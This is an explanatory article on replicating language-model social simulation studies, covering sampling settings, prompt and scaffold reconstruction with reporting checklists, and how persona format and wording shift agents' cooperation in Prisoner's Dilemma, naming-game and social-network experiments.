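# Replicating language-model simulation studies and attributing changes in behaviour to the model or the prompt

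## What a language-model simulation study is and what replicating one means

In a language-model simulation study, one or more language-model agents act in a described situation, and their behaviour is the result. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An agent is a language model together with the role and choices that researchers give it. Researchers have used agents in place of survey respondents, players in a game and users of a social network, and have counted, for example, how many respondents called a price unfair or how often two players cooperated. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers use such studies to explore social mechanisms and now also to try out content-moderation rules and inform decisions in public health and policy.

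Replicating a simulation study means repeating it closely enough that its result should recur, and testing whether it does. This is harder than running an ordinary program twice because a language model's output is partly random and can change with small differences in the text it receives. Providers also update and withdraw models, sometimes within months of a study's publication.

### Kinds of study

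In the simplest kind of simulation study, a single model answers as a participant. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) reused a survey question that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in 1986. It asked whether it was fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 on the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of the human respondents called it unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues put the question to OpenAI's GPT-4 after a line of text that gave the agent one of six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and they varied the new price between $16 and $100. They collected 100 answers to each of the 24 combinations, without showing any agent another's answer. Agents with left-leaning personas always condemned the rise to $20, while conservative and libertarian ones were more tolerant.

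In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) used names to create a pool of simulated subjects. In their version of the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a responder part of $10, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. The study tested every whole-dollar offer with 10,000 pairs of names. With the most capable model in that experiment, simulated responders nearly always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, much as people do. With the smaller models, the size of the offer did not affect how often responders accepted.

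A repeated game adds a history of earlier rounds. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a second paper from 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing. The agent plays against either a fixed rule, such as copying the opponent's last move, or another agent.

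The largest designs are societies of agents with memory. The same two papers describe a simulated social network of 100 agents, each with a short biography and a fixed opinion on AI regulation. In each of 15 rounds, each agent has a default probability of 0.3 of becoming active. An active agent sees up to five of its neighbours' posts from the last two rounds, then posts, reposts, replies or stays silent. One outcome is stance assortativity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when agents interact with like-minded agents more than they would under random mixing.

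A run is one simulation of a game or society from its starting state to its end. A condition is one fixed combination of model, prompt and settings. Ye and colleagues made 30 runs under each condition.

### One agent's turn

Ye and colleagues published their prompts for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a reader can follow a single turn. Suppose agent A cooperated and agent B defected in round 1. The scaffold, which is the code around the model, stores this as two actions and two payoffs, 0 and 5.

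To get A's second move, the scaffold first turns that state into text. This text, the full prompt, starts with a persona (a strategic participant who wants to maximise long-term payoff), A's role label, the number of rounds and the payoffs, followed by the history. In the table version, the first row of the history gives the round number, A's action, B's action, A's 0 points and B's 5. B's prompt has the same row with the columns swapped. The prompt ends with a request for a reply in JSON, a format of labelled fields that a program can read, with one field for the action and one for a short reason.

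The model then samples a reply, and the scaffold parses it by reading "Cooperate" or "Defect" from the action field. If the reply is not valid JSON, the parser searches the raw text for a JSON object. If that search and one retry both fail, the scaffold records a defection. Anyone repeating the study needs to know about this last rule, because a model that formats its replies badly will appear less cooperative than one that formats them well, even if both follow the same strategy.

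Once both agents have moved, the scaffold calculates the payoffs and adds a row to the history in the next prompt. The agent has no memory apart from this text. The social network simulation uses the same loop, but its prompt has a numbered list of neighbours' posts instead of a payoff table. If an agent's reply refers to a post that isn't on the list, the scaffold treats it as an ordinary post or as no post.

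Some studies need a further step to classify the model's reply, because the reply is free prose. Aher and colleagues simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells the participant to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The model writes a sentence about what the participant does, and the study uses a second prompt to determine whether the participant shocked the victim. The result determines which scripted event the scaffold adds to the record, and this repeats for up to 30 shock levels. Because each measurement affects what happens next, one misread sentence changes the rest of the run.

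### Sampling, temperature and seed

A language model does not compute a reply directly. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Two settings alter the draw. If the model gives token *i* the raw score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

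At *T* = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, and lower values make the most likely token even more likely. The second setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to the point where their probabilities add up to a given total.

If a model chooses a move with a single token, and cooperation has a probability of 80% and defection 20% at a temperature of *T* = 1, the odds are 4 to 1. At *T* = 0.3 they become 4 raised to the power 1/0.3, or about 102 to 1, and cooperation rises to 99%. If the software applies a top-p of 0.95 after temperature, the order common implementations use, cooperation alone exceeds that threshold and defection cannot occur. Aher and colleagues set both temperature and top-p to 1, and Horton and colleagues also used a temperature of 1, whereas Ye and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.95. Sampling settings therefore determine how much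 of the model's variety can appear in a study's results, and they can eliminate an unusual action.

A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, so that the same seed yields the same sequence of draws. Simulation studies use random draws in at least two places. The scaffold uses them to decide which agents are active or whom to prompt first, and the model uses them to produce each token. If only the scaffold's seed is fixed, the model's draws can still vary. Even fixing both seeds may not yield identical text, because the arithmetic that produces the token probabilities can vary slightly between calls.

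Ye and colleagues express this in notation: an outcome *Y*(θ, ξ) depends on the configuration θ, which the researcher sets, and on the random realisation ξ. Two runs of one condition share θ and differ in ξ. The more decisions each run contains, the more likely the two are to diverge. Two agents over ten rounds make 20 decisions. If each decision has a 99% chance of coming out the usual way, all 20 do with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The social network averages 30 active agents over 15 rounds, which makes 450 decisions, and 0.99⁴⁵⁰ is about 1%. Each unusual decision then enters other agents' prompts and changes the probabilities of later decisions.

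### Exact re-run, replication and robustness check

Three activities go by overlapping names, and they differ in what the researcher holds fixed.

| Activity | What stays the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact re-run | Model, full prompt, scaffold and settings | Only the random draws |
| Replication | Enough of the original that its result should recur | Details that nobody can now recover, and the random draws |
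| Robustness check | The claim under test | A choice on which the claim should not depend, varied on purpose |

An exact re-run is the strictest form of replication, but it is often impossible. The first draft of the study by Horton and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 that are now deprecated, so anyone repeating it without access to those models has to use a different one.

Published papers use these terms less consistently. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, warn that some disciplines swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability". They follow Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) in defining replicability as getting the same reported results from the same data, code and model. They define robustness as getting similar findings from the same data under other reasonable models, versions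 or prompts, and reproducibility as getting similar findings from new data with the same model. Horton and colleagues call their experiments reproducible at the push of a button "with almost any LLM", but a run on another model would count as a robustness check under the definitions in the table. Readers who see any of these terms should therefore check what the researchers kept constant.

### Recovering a distribution

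Timoneda and Vallejo Vera trace the older ideal of replication in political science to Gary King in 1995. Under this ideal, researchers share "data and code" from which another researcher can regenerate the published numbers exactly. Methods with a random element could meet this standard because a seed fixed the randomness. The standard was always fragile because it requires the same computing environment as the original, and studies that use language models mostly cannot meet it.

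Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that a replication should recover a similar distribution of results, within margins set beforehand, rather than identical results. One pass of a model over a task is a single draw from a distribution of possible results, so researchers should repeat the pass and report the centre and the spread. They point out that work with people never met the stricter test either, because two trained coders with the same codebook label some texts differently, and the same coder might label some differently a year later.

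Barrie, Palmer and Spirling are more pessimistic. They gave one model the same labelling tasks over several months and, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report, found enough variation to change later statistical results. They concluded that work with proprietary models is neither exactly replicable nor independent of the particular tool. The disagreement is over where the variation comes from. Repeated passes can measure random scatter around a stable centre, but if the provider has altered the model, a hundred passes in one afternoon will measure only the current version, very precisely, and won't reveal the change. The only locally installed model in the comparison, an open-weight Llama, varied less than the human coders, which suggests that much of the problem comes from how the model is accessed rather than from sampling.

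The proposal is about labelling texts and needs one adjustment to apply to simulations. In labelling, chance errors on separate texts largely cancel out. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, for example, obtained accuracy scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 from three passes of Google's Gemma 4. In a simulated game or society, an early chance event affects everything after it, so its effects may not cancel out. Each whole run therefore counts as one draw, however many decisions it contains, and results can vary widely between runs.

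### Repeating a simulation and repeating a human experiment

"Replication" has another meaning in this literature. When Aher and colleagues write about replicating the Milgram study, they mean that a model's simulated participants behaved as Milgram's human participants had. In the simulation, 75 of 100 participants continued to the final shock, compared with 26 of 40 (65%) in the original. Horton and colleagues instead say that they "recapitulate" human experiments, because they do not regard their own as direct copies.

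A simulation can replicate well and still fail to match human behaviour. Aher and colleagues also asked simulated participants to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. With the more recent models, most participants gave exactly the right figure, which real crowds do not. A second team using the same models would very probably get the same result. Replicating a simulation shows that the result holds for the simulated system, but human data are needed to establish whether it also holds for people.

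### Four suspects

When two simulation studies disagree, the difference can come from the model, the prompt and scaffold, the measurement, or chance. For example, the two papers by Ye and colleagues both simulated 100 agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.2 on a social network for 15 rounds, with 30 runs per condition, and both doubled the feed from five posts to ten. Stance assortativity rose from 0.247 to 0.277 (p = 0.014) in the position paper, but by only 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.021) in the empirical paper.

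Both papers use a model with the same name, but one name can cover different versions at different dates. The main scaffold settings also match, though two scaffolds with the same feed size and memory length can still load different networks. The papers use different significance tests, and only the second corrects for multiple comparisons. That could make a significant result non-significant, but it could not shrink the difference between two averages from 0.030 to 0.001. A different way of sorting the five opinions into groups could shrink it that much.

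Chance could plausibly explain the gap between the studies. The p-value and the interval imply standard errors of roughly 0.012 and 0.010, which combine to about 0.016 for the gap. The gap is 0.029, a little under two standard errors, so two samples of 30 runs could differ by this much even if nothing else had changed. More runs would test that explanation. A difference in measurement is easier to test, because it only requires applying one formula to both sets of saved records.

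## Reconstructing the original prompts and agent code

Before running the simulation, a replicator has to recover the text that the original agents received and the rules the scaffold used to turn their replies into actions. Papers often cover both in a few sentences. A reader can tell from "agents remember their recent interactions" that a memory exists, but a programmer who has to build it also needs to know how many interactions it holds, whether the newest comes first, how each entry is formatted and what happens when the text gets too long. Two programmers could settle these points differently without contradicting the paper and end up with different simulations.

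### The ODD standard for agent-based models

Modellers faced this problem long before language models. An agent-based model is a computer simulation of individual units, such as fish or households, that act and interact according to rules. Early descriptions of these models were often too incomplete for anyone to rebuild them, and in 2006 ecological modellers proposed a standard format called ODD, for Overview, Design concepts and Details. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out its second update. An ODD description has seven parts in a fixed order: the model's purpose and the patterns used to judge it; its entities and their variables; the schedule of events; the design concepts; the starting state; any outside data; and the submodels, which are the equations and rules for each process.

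Even with a standard format, many descriptions leave out too much for someone to rebuild the model. Grimm and colleagues think this is mainly because modellers describe their mental picture of the model, which is simpler than the program. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". They also recommend linking each part of the description to the code that implements it, either by using the same names in both or by listing the relevant files and functions. The code should also come with a record of its software environment, such as library versions and the operating system, because these can affect how it runs.

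A language-model agent has no equation to put under "submodels" in an ODD description, so that section would have to explain how the scaffold builds each prompt and handles each reply. ODD has no entries for either.

### Five more blocks for language models

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, keep the seven parts of ODD and add five blocks for studies with language-model agents.

| Block | What it covers | Number of items |
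|---|---|---|
| A. Cognitive architecture | What the agent has in view at each step, what it stores and how it retrieves it, its possible actions, its tools and its channel to other agents | 9 |
| B. Identity | Where personas come from, their exact wording, how agents differ and whether personas change | 6 |
| C. Inference configuration | Models, providers, decoding settings and the order of calls | 2 for the whole system, 6 for each model |
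| D. Behavioural submodel | How the scaffold builds each prompt and turns the reply into an action | 2 for the whole system, 15 for each call |
| E. Validation | Points of comparison, number of runs, variation and controls | 10 |

Blocks C and D can each hold several records. Block C has one for each model, so if one model plays the participant and another classifies its replies, they are recorded separately. This block matters most when the replicator has to choose a model. Block D has a record for each place in the code that calls a model. A simple two-player game may have one such place, while an agent that also summarises its memories and writes plans has several. Downes and colleagues ask for a full record of the main call (the one that produces the agent's behaviour) and a short list of the others.

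Most of the recovery work falls under Block D. Its fixed text has to be verbatim, because a paraphrase is a new prompt. The way the scaffold turns variables into text also has to match the original exactly, because Ye and colleagues moved the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points by changing only the layout of a persona. Chat models take their input in labelled messages, so the record also needs to show which message each piece of text went in. A system message usually holds standing instructions and a user message the current request, but a scaffold can put the agent's memory in either one.

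A replicator needs exact numbers for an agent's memory. "The most relevant memories" could mean three or thirty, and if the full history exceeds a limit, the scaffold has to cut or summarise something. How options are presented also matters, since a model may favour whichever comes first in a list. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), a study of how groups of agents settle on a shared name, dealt with this by shuffling the list for every agent at every interaction. A replicator who overlooked the shuffle would reintroduce the order effect.

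The remaining questions are about how the scaffold handles the model's reply. If the parser finds no usable action, the scaffold may ask again, with the same prompt or a corrected one. If every attempt fails, it might skip the turn, choose an action at random or use a default. In Ye and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, the default is defection, so an opponent that copies the agent's last move would defect after a failed parse, carrying the error into the next round. The failure rate belongs in the results, because without it readers can't tell whether the default had any influence.

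### What 28 published studies leave open

Downes and colleagues used their list to review 28 simulation studies from 2023 to 2026. For each item, the coder asked whether an independent programmer could determine it from the paper and its linked material or would have to guess. An item scored 2 if it was clear, 1 if the study left some relevant aspect open and 0 if the study gave no information about it. The table lists the fifteen items for a model call, which replicators can also use as a checklist. The totals vary because some items did not apply to every study, or the coder could not obtain the supplementary material.

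| Item | What to write down | Studies with a score of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which variables enter the prompt | 22 of 27 |
| Output | The form the reply should take | 12 of 20 |
| Fixed text | Every unchanging instruction, word for word | 13 of 22 |
| Rendering | How each variable becomes text | 11 of 22 |
| Order and placement | The sequence of the parts, and which message each belongs to | 2 of 22 |
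| History | How many past events the prompt includes, and the rule for selecting them | 12 of 28 |
| Truncation | What the scaffold cuts or summarises, and at what length | 11 of 27 |
| Token budget | The maximum length, and what goes first when the text exceeds it | 0 of 28 |
| Options | How the prompt presents the available actions | 15 of 21 |
| Parser | The exact procedure for finding the action in the reply | 3 of 28 |
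| Validity | Which readable replies are still unacceptable | 3 of 28 |
| Retries | How many, and whether the prompt changes | 0 of 27 |
| Final failure | What the agent then does, and what other agents see | 0 of 26 |
| Failure rate | The share of calls that failed | 0 of 27 |
| Framework | The name and version of any outside library that does part of this work | 0 of 17 |

The review's headline figure is that 77% of scores (236 of 306) were below 2 on the twelve items from fixed text to failure rate. Downes and colleagues call these items "undetermined", but the figure includes items that a study partly determined. Their item counts give 133 scores of 0 (43%) and 103 scores of 1 (34%). No study had a main call with full marks on all twelve items. Studies reported reply handling much less fully than prompt building. 85% gave no retry policy, and 93% gave no parse-failure rate.

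These percentages are rough. A single coder applied a new scoring scheme, so agreement between coders is unknown, and choosing between a score of 1 and a score of 2 takes judgement. Downes and colleagues describe the 77% as indicative. The near-absence of retry and failure information is less doubtful, because it rests mostly on scores of 0.

### Eight versions of one naming game

To find out whether such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt the naming game from Ashery and colleagues. At each step, the scaffold picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a name from a shared pool. Both agents earn 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. The prompt contains the agent's last five interactions and does not mention that the agent belongs to a larger group. A convention has formed once everyone keeps choosing the same name.

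In the version with two names, M and Q, Ashery and colleagues found that agents without any history had no detectable preference. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 replies. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M, and Ashery and colleagues concluded that a collective preference can arise from the interactions themselves. Barrie and Tornberg attribute the results to material in the models' training data in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage* (2025). Ashery and colleagues dispute this explanation in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025).

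Downes and colleagues chose this study because they consider it well documented, with a full prompt in the supplement and public code. In their own review, however, the study's main call averaged 0.64 out of 2, below the overall average of 0.90, so a second coder would be especially useful here.

They identified six choices that a programmer would have to make and built a baseline from their best reading of the main text. In the baseline, the prompt addresses the model as an outside observer who predicts what "Player 1" will do. The memory is a table with the newest interaction first, and the score covers only the interactions in memory. After a failed parse, the scaffold retries up to three times and then picks a name at random. Seven variants each changed one of these choices, with two alternatives for the memory layout. They ran each of the eight versions 20 times with Anthropic's Claude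 Sonnet 4.6.

| Version | Runs that settled on M | 95% interval | Rounds until 95% of pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 of 20 | 18–57% | 16.1 |
| Memory as narrative text | 9 of 20 | 26–66% | 15.6 |
| Memory as JSON | 6 of 20 | 15–52% | 17.6 |
| Oldest interaction first | 9 of 20 | 26–66% | 19.9 |
| Score for the whole game | 7 of 20 | 18–57% | 14.9 |
| Every agent paired once per round | 11 of 20 | 34–74% | 19.4 |
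| Random name straight after a failed parse | 7 of 20 | 18–57% | 15.3 |
| Agent addressed as a player | 20 of 20 | 84–100% | 5.3 |

Addressing the agent as a player raised the share of runs that settled on M from 35% to 100%, and the groups converged about three times as fast. In the other six variants, the share ranged from 30% to 55%. With 20 runs per variant, Downes and colleagues could not distinguish any of these six from the baseline, though they might have missed smaller effects.

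### A missed instruction

Ashery and colleagues state in their main text that the prompt positions the agent as an outside observer forecasting the next round. The player version, which begins "You are playing", contradicts that description, and Downes and colleagues do not present it as another reasonable reading of the paper. Many programmers would still write it after reading that agents play a naming game, so the experiment tests what happens when someone overlooks an instruction that is in the paper. Four of the other choices were in the supplement. Only the rule for failed parses was open, and changing it made no difference to the share of M, unsurprisingly, because only 127 of about 32,000 calls failed.

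The baseline does not match the original prompt either. The prompt in the original supplement asks which action Player 1 "should" play, whereas the baseline asks which name Player 1 "will" choose. A recommendation can differ from a prediction, for instance if the model predicts that a player will make a mistake. The original study also requests the answer before the reason and limits each reply to six tokens, so the model chooses before writing any reasoning. The re-implementation allows 1,024 tokens and encourages the model to reason step by step. Copying the supplement's prompt word for word would have avoided both differences.

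The result also doesn't show what would happen in the original system. Downes and colleagues used a different model, set the temperature to 0.7 and limited each draw to the 40 most likely tokens, while the original used 0.5 and 10. They therefore claim only that their own re-implementation is sensitive to the wording. Matching the published outcome is also not a valid way to pick the most faithful version, because the outcome depended on the model even when the prompt stayed the same. The player version settled on M in 20 of 20 runs, which looks most like the Llama 3.1 result, but in the original study Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on M in only 26 of 40 runs.

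The new model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had an initial preference. With an empty memory and the baseline prompt, it chose M in 68% of 300 replies. The original claim concerned agents with no initial preference, so this re-implementation cannot test it.

The cause of the jump to 100% is also unclear, and the measure of letter preference that Downes and colleagues used does not capture it. They compared how the model responded to two mirror-image histories. In one, the agent had played M against Q and then Q against M; in the other, the letters were swapped. A model that treated the letters alike would choose M after the first history as often as Q after the second. In the original study, Llama 3.1 favoured M by 40 percentage points on this measure. The baseline favoured M by 20 points, but most of its runs settled on Q, while the player version favoured Q by 24 points and all 20 of its runs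 settled on M. Chance could explain the mismatch in the baseline, as Downes and colleagues suggest, but it is a poor explanation for the result in the player version.

### Configuration files that also run the simulation

A written description can stop matching the program, however good the checklist. One remedy is to make the description part of the program. Downes and colleagues designed Block D so that a configuration file, a text file of settings that a program reads when it starts, can serve as the documentation.

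*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) divides a simulation into the four groups of components that EASE is named after: environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation. The environment determines what each agent sees and how its intended action takes effect. The agent group covers the model, instructions, persona, memory and reasoning steps. The engine controls which agents act, when and how often, and the evaluation group contains the measurements. SiliSocS, the team's open-source software, assembles a simulation from these components and saves the complete configuration, random seeds, event logs and agent actions of every run. A separate study file links each run to the hypothesis it was meant to test.

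ODD+LLM applies to any code, including old studies that nobody will rewrite, and it covers retries and failure rates, which are not separate components in EASE. To use EASE, researchers must build or rebuild their simulation from its components, but they can then change one component while keeping the rest fixed.

An engine setting can determine whether a simulation shows a significant effect. Sarangi and colleagues simulated social media with either a chronological timeline or one from a recommendation algorithm, using ten runs per condition. With a limit of 12 actions per turn, agents averaged 11.2 actions on the chronological timeline and 11.4 on the recommended one, and the difference was not significant. With a limit of 20, the averages were 15.6 and 16.9, and the difference was significant. The lower limit had hidden the effect because nearly every agent was close to it. A replicator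 who guessed 12 when the original used 20 would probably have reported a failed replication.

Sarangi and colleagues also rebuilt another team's simulation of echo chambers, in which agents exchange opinions with their neighbours in a network. For each run, both teams measured the change in polarisation (the variance of opinions), neighbour correlation (how closely an agent's opinion tracks those of its neighbours) and disagreement between neighbours.

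| Network | Study | Polarisation | Neighbour correlation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free (a few agents have very many links) | Original | +0.584 | +0.670 | −0.471 |
| | Rebuilt | +0.590 | +0.579 | −0.362 |
| Small-world (local links with some shortcuts) | Original | +0.584 | +0.400 | −0.185 |
| | Rebuilt | +0.520 | +0.296 | +0.023 |
| Random | Original | +0.936 | +0.486 | +0.164 |
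| | Rebuilt | +0.460 | +0.353 | +0.048 |

The results for the scale-free network were close to the original. On the random network, polarisation rose only half as much, and on the small-world network the fall in disagreement disappeared. When Sarangi and colleagues ran the original team's own code, its results also differed from the published figures but kept the general trends, so these gaps do not necessarily mean that the rebuilt version contains a mistake. Running the original code is a useful control because it separates errors in the rebuild from causes that would affect any attempt, such as random variation (the rebuilt figures average only five runs) and changes to the model behind the provider's interface.

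An experiment can be flawed even if its configuration is complete. Sarangi and colleagues point out that a prompt may reveal the outcome under study, and that a configuration file only makes such a flaw easier to find.

### The order of work

A replicator should start by filling in the checklist from the paper, noting the source of every entry. Gaps will usually appear at once. *Reproducibility Report for Homo Silicus Study by John Horton*, an unfinished attempt to repeat the snow-shovel study from its first draft, found that the draft did not include every exact prompt. The replicator planned to write the missing prompts himself and then test paraphrases.

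The next source to check is the supplement, which takes precedence over a summary in the main text. For the naming game, it contains the exact prompt, the layout of the history and the decoding settings. Anyone who reads only the main text will write a prompt that asks for a forecast, as happened in the re-implementation.

The replicator should next obtain the code, ideally the version from the time of the experiments, since authors may edit a public repository after publication. The parts that assemble the messages, call the model and read the reply need the closest examination. The replicator should also look up the defaults of every library involved, because a library can set a temperature or a number of retries that the authors' code doesn't specify. If the printed prompt differs from the one in the code, the replicator should record both and look for evidence of which one produced the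 results.

Saved logs can often show whether the rebuilt scaffold matches the original. If they contain complete prompts, the replicator can load a recorded state into the scaffold and compare the prompt it produces with the recorded one, character by character. Feeding the recorded replies to the rebuilt parser should also produce the recorded actions. Neither test calls the model, so both work even after the provider has withdrawn it.

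Writing to the authors should come only after that, with questions narrow enough to answer from memory or a quick look at a file. "Did the memory go in the system message or the user message?" is more likely to get a useful reply than a request for more detail about the prompts.

The replicator should keep a written list of guesses about whatever is still unknown. Each entry should give the possible readings, the chosen one, the reason for choosing it and whether it could plausibly affect behaviour. The list should be finished before the first run, so that the results cannot influence the choices. The replicator can also use it later to select which choices to vary in a robustness check. The naming-game re-implementation would need at least one entry. Downes and colleagues report about 200 calls per run. If each of the 24 agents acts once per round, 200 calls cover about eight rounds, but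 the baseline needed 16 to converge. "Round" may have another meaning, or the figure may count pairs of calls, since 16 rounds of 12 pairs make 192.

### One model call, filled in

The specification below condenses the one Downes and colleagues give for the baseline of their naming game. A working version would include the fixed text in full.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Player 1's recent interactions and score; the pool of names |
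| Output | One name, M or Q |
| Fixed text | Rules and payoffs for an observer of two players; Player 1's aim of maximising their own points; a request to predict Player 1's next choice |
| Rendering | A table with columns for round, Player 1, Player 2 and payoff; if the memory is empty, a sentence to that effect |
| Order and placement | System message: rules, reply format, then history with the newest interaction first. User message: the question |
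| History | The last five interactions |
| Truncation | Older interactions drop out |
| Token budget | 1,024 tokens for the reply; no rule for shortening the prompt, which is always brief |
| Options | A list in a new random order at every call |
| Parser | The first word after "CHOICE:", in capitals or lower case and without quotation marks; otherwise the last line that consists only of a name from the pool |
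| Validity | The name must be in the pool |
| Retries | Up to three, with the same prompt |
| Final failure | A random name from the pool, which other agents see as an ordinary choice |
| Failure rate | 0.4% (127 of about 32,000 calls, across all eight versions) |
| Framework | None |

Writing out the parser like this lets a reader check it for mistakes. The parser ignores case and takes the first match, so if the model writes "one possible choice: Q" while reasoning and ends with "CHOICE: M", the scaffold records Q. Because Q is a valid name, the 0.4% does not include this error.

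## Checking which changes of wording and format alter the outcome

After listing their guesses, a replicator can run robustness checks to find out which of the open choices change the outcome. Many of these choices are between versions of a text that a person would read as equivalent, such as a persona written as a paragraph or as a list.

### Same meaning, different prompt

A model computes its token probabilities from the exact sequence of tokens in the prompt, including line breaks and column labels. Prompts with the same meaning but different wording or format are therefore different inputs. A model may respond similarly to many paraphrases, but only a test can show whether it does so for a particular pair.

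Ye and colleagues tested three versions of the persona in their Prisoner's Dilemma: a short paragraph, a list of four bullets, and a table with row labels such as "Goal" and "Style". All three describe a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and adjusts its strategy to gain an advantage. Two agents with the same model and persona then played each other.

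With GPT-5.2, cooperation was 98.2% with the paragraph version and 23.0% with the bulleted version, a fall of 75.2 percentage points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). The same gap is 76 points in the position paper. The table below, from the later empirical paper by Ye and colleagues, shows changes in cooperation between two agents, in percentage points. "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

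| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: paragraph to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: paragraph to table | −1.2 (n.s.) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Persona: bullets to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 (n.s.) | −6.3 (n.s.) |
| Instructions: standard to moral | +19.3 | +0.8 (n.s.) | −9.0 (n.s.) | +2.2 |
| Instructions: standard to risk | +4.7 (n.s.) | +3.3 | −7.5 (n.s.) | −6.7 |
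| History: largest difference among four formats | 6.2 | 2.7 (n.s.) | 13.8 (n.s.) | 1.0 (n.s.) |

Changing the paragraph to bullets alters some of the wording as well as the layout. For example, "staying competitive" is a subordinate phrase in the paragraph but part of a separate instruction in the bullets. Comparing the bullets with the table isolates the effect of format better, because their four instructions match word for word and only the layout, heading and row labels differ. Switching between these two formats changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 74 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 63. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about equally with the bullets and the table, but 36 points less with either than with the paragraph, so the rewording may matter more than the layout for Gemini.

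The position paper describes DeepSeek V3.2 as shifting by about 1 point, but that figure applies only to the comparison between paragraphs and bullets. The model's largest persona effect was 7.7 points.

### Play against fixed opponents

Each model also played against four simple programs: one copied the model's last move, one chose at random, one always cooperated and one always defected. Against the program that always cooperates, a model earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so its average score shows how often it defected. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table persona than with the paragraph. This is the largest gap possible against that program, so the model must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph. With bullets it earned 1.46 points less per round than with the table, or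 about 3.54, so it defected in roughly 27% of rounds.

Yet when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the results for the paragraph and table formats differed by only 1.2 points. A replicator who tested only that pairing would have concluded that using a table made little difference.

Switching from paragraph to bullets, by contrast, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation less against the four fixed opponents (27 points on average) than when two agents played each other (75 points). The effect may be larger between two agents because each agent's defections enter the other's history. With DeepSeek V3.2, the same switch had a larger effect against fixed opponents (10 points) than between two agents (1 point). A robustness check therefore has to use the setting that the claim is about.

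### Instructions and history

The three versions of the game instructions differ in content as well as tone. Only the standard version names the Prisoner's Dilemma, which a model may know from its training data. The moral version offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. The risk version describes cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as riskier, although defection is the safer move because it never earns less than 1 point, while cooperation can earn 0. GPT-5.2 was the only model in which the moral version clearly raised cooperation.

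Ye and colleagues compared presenting the history as a table and as a narrative, each with and without summary statistics. The format had a small but statistically significant effect in GPT-5.2. The difference was larger in Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 13.8 points, but not significant. This leaves open whether the format matters for Gemini, so it would be a mistake to list it as a harmless choice.

GPT-5.2 also cooperated at different rates with the same paragraph persona in two tests. The rate was 98.2% in the persona test. In the test of instructions, the moral version added 19.3 points, so the rate under the standard version cannot have exceeded 80.7%. Either the two tests differed in some other part of the full prompt or in the settings, or repeated batches of 30 runs vary more than the interval indicates. A replicator should explain this difference first, since it is larger than most of the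 effects in the table.

### The social network

In the social network simulation, the agents' personas were either bullets or prose. The bullets gave an agent's stance on AI regulation as a number from −2 to 2 with a key, while the prose put it into words. Ye and colleagues also varied three settings: activation probability, memory and feed size. These are the changes in stance assortativity, the tendency to interact with like-minded agents:

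| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: bullets to prose | −0.194 | −0.002 (n.s.) | −0.035 | −0.023 (n.s.) |
| Activation probability: 0.3 to 0.5 | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
| Memory: 2 to 4 rounds | −0.009 (n.s.) | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
| Feed: 5 to 10 posts | +0.001 (n.s.) | +0.010 (n.s.) | +0.015 | +0.008 (n.s.) |

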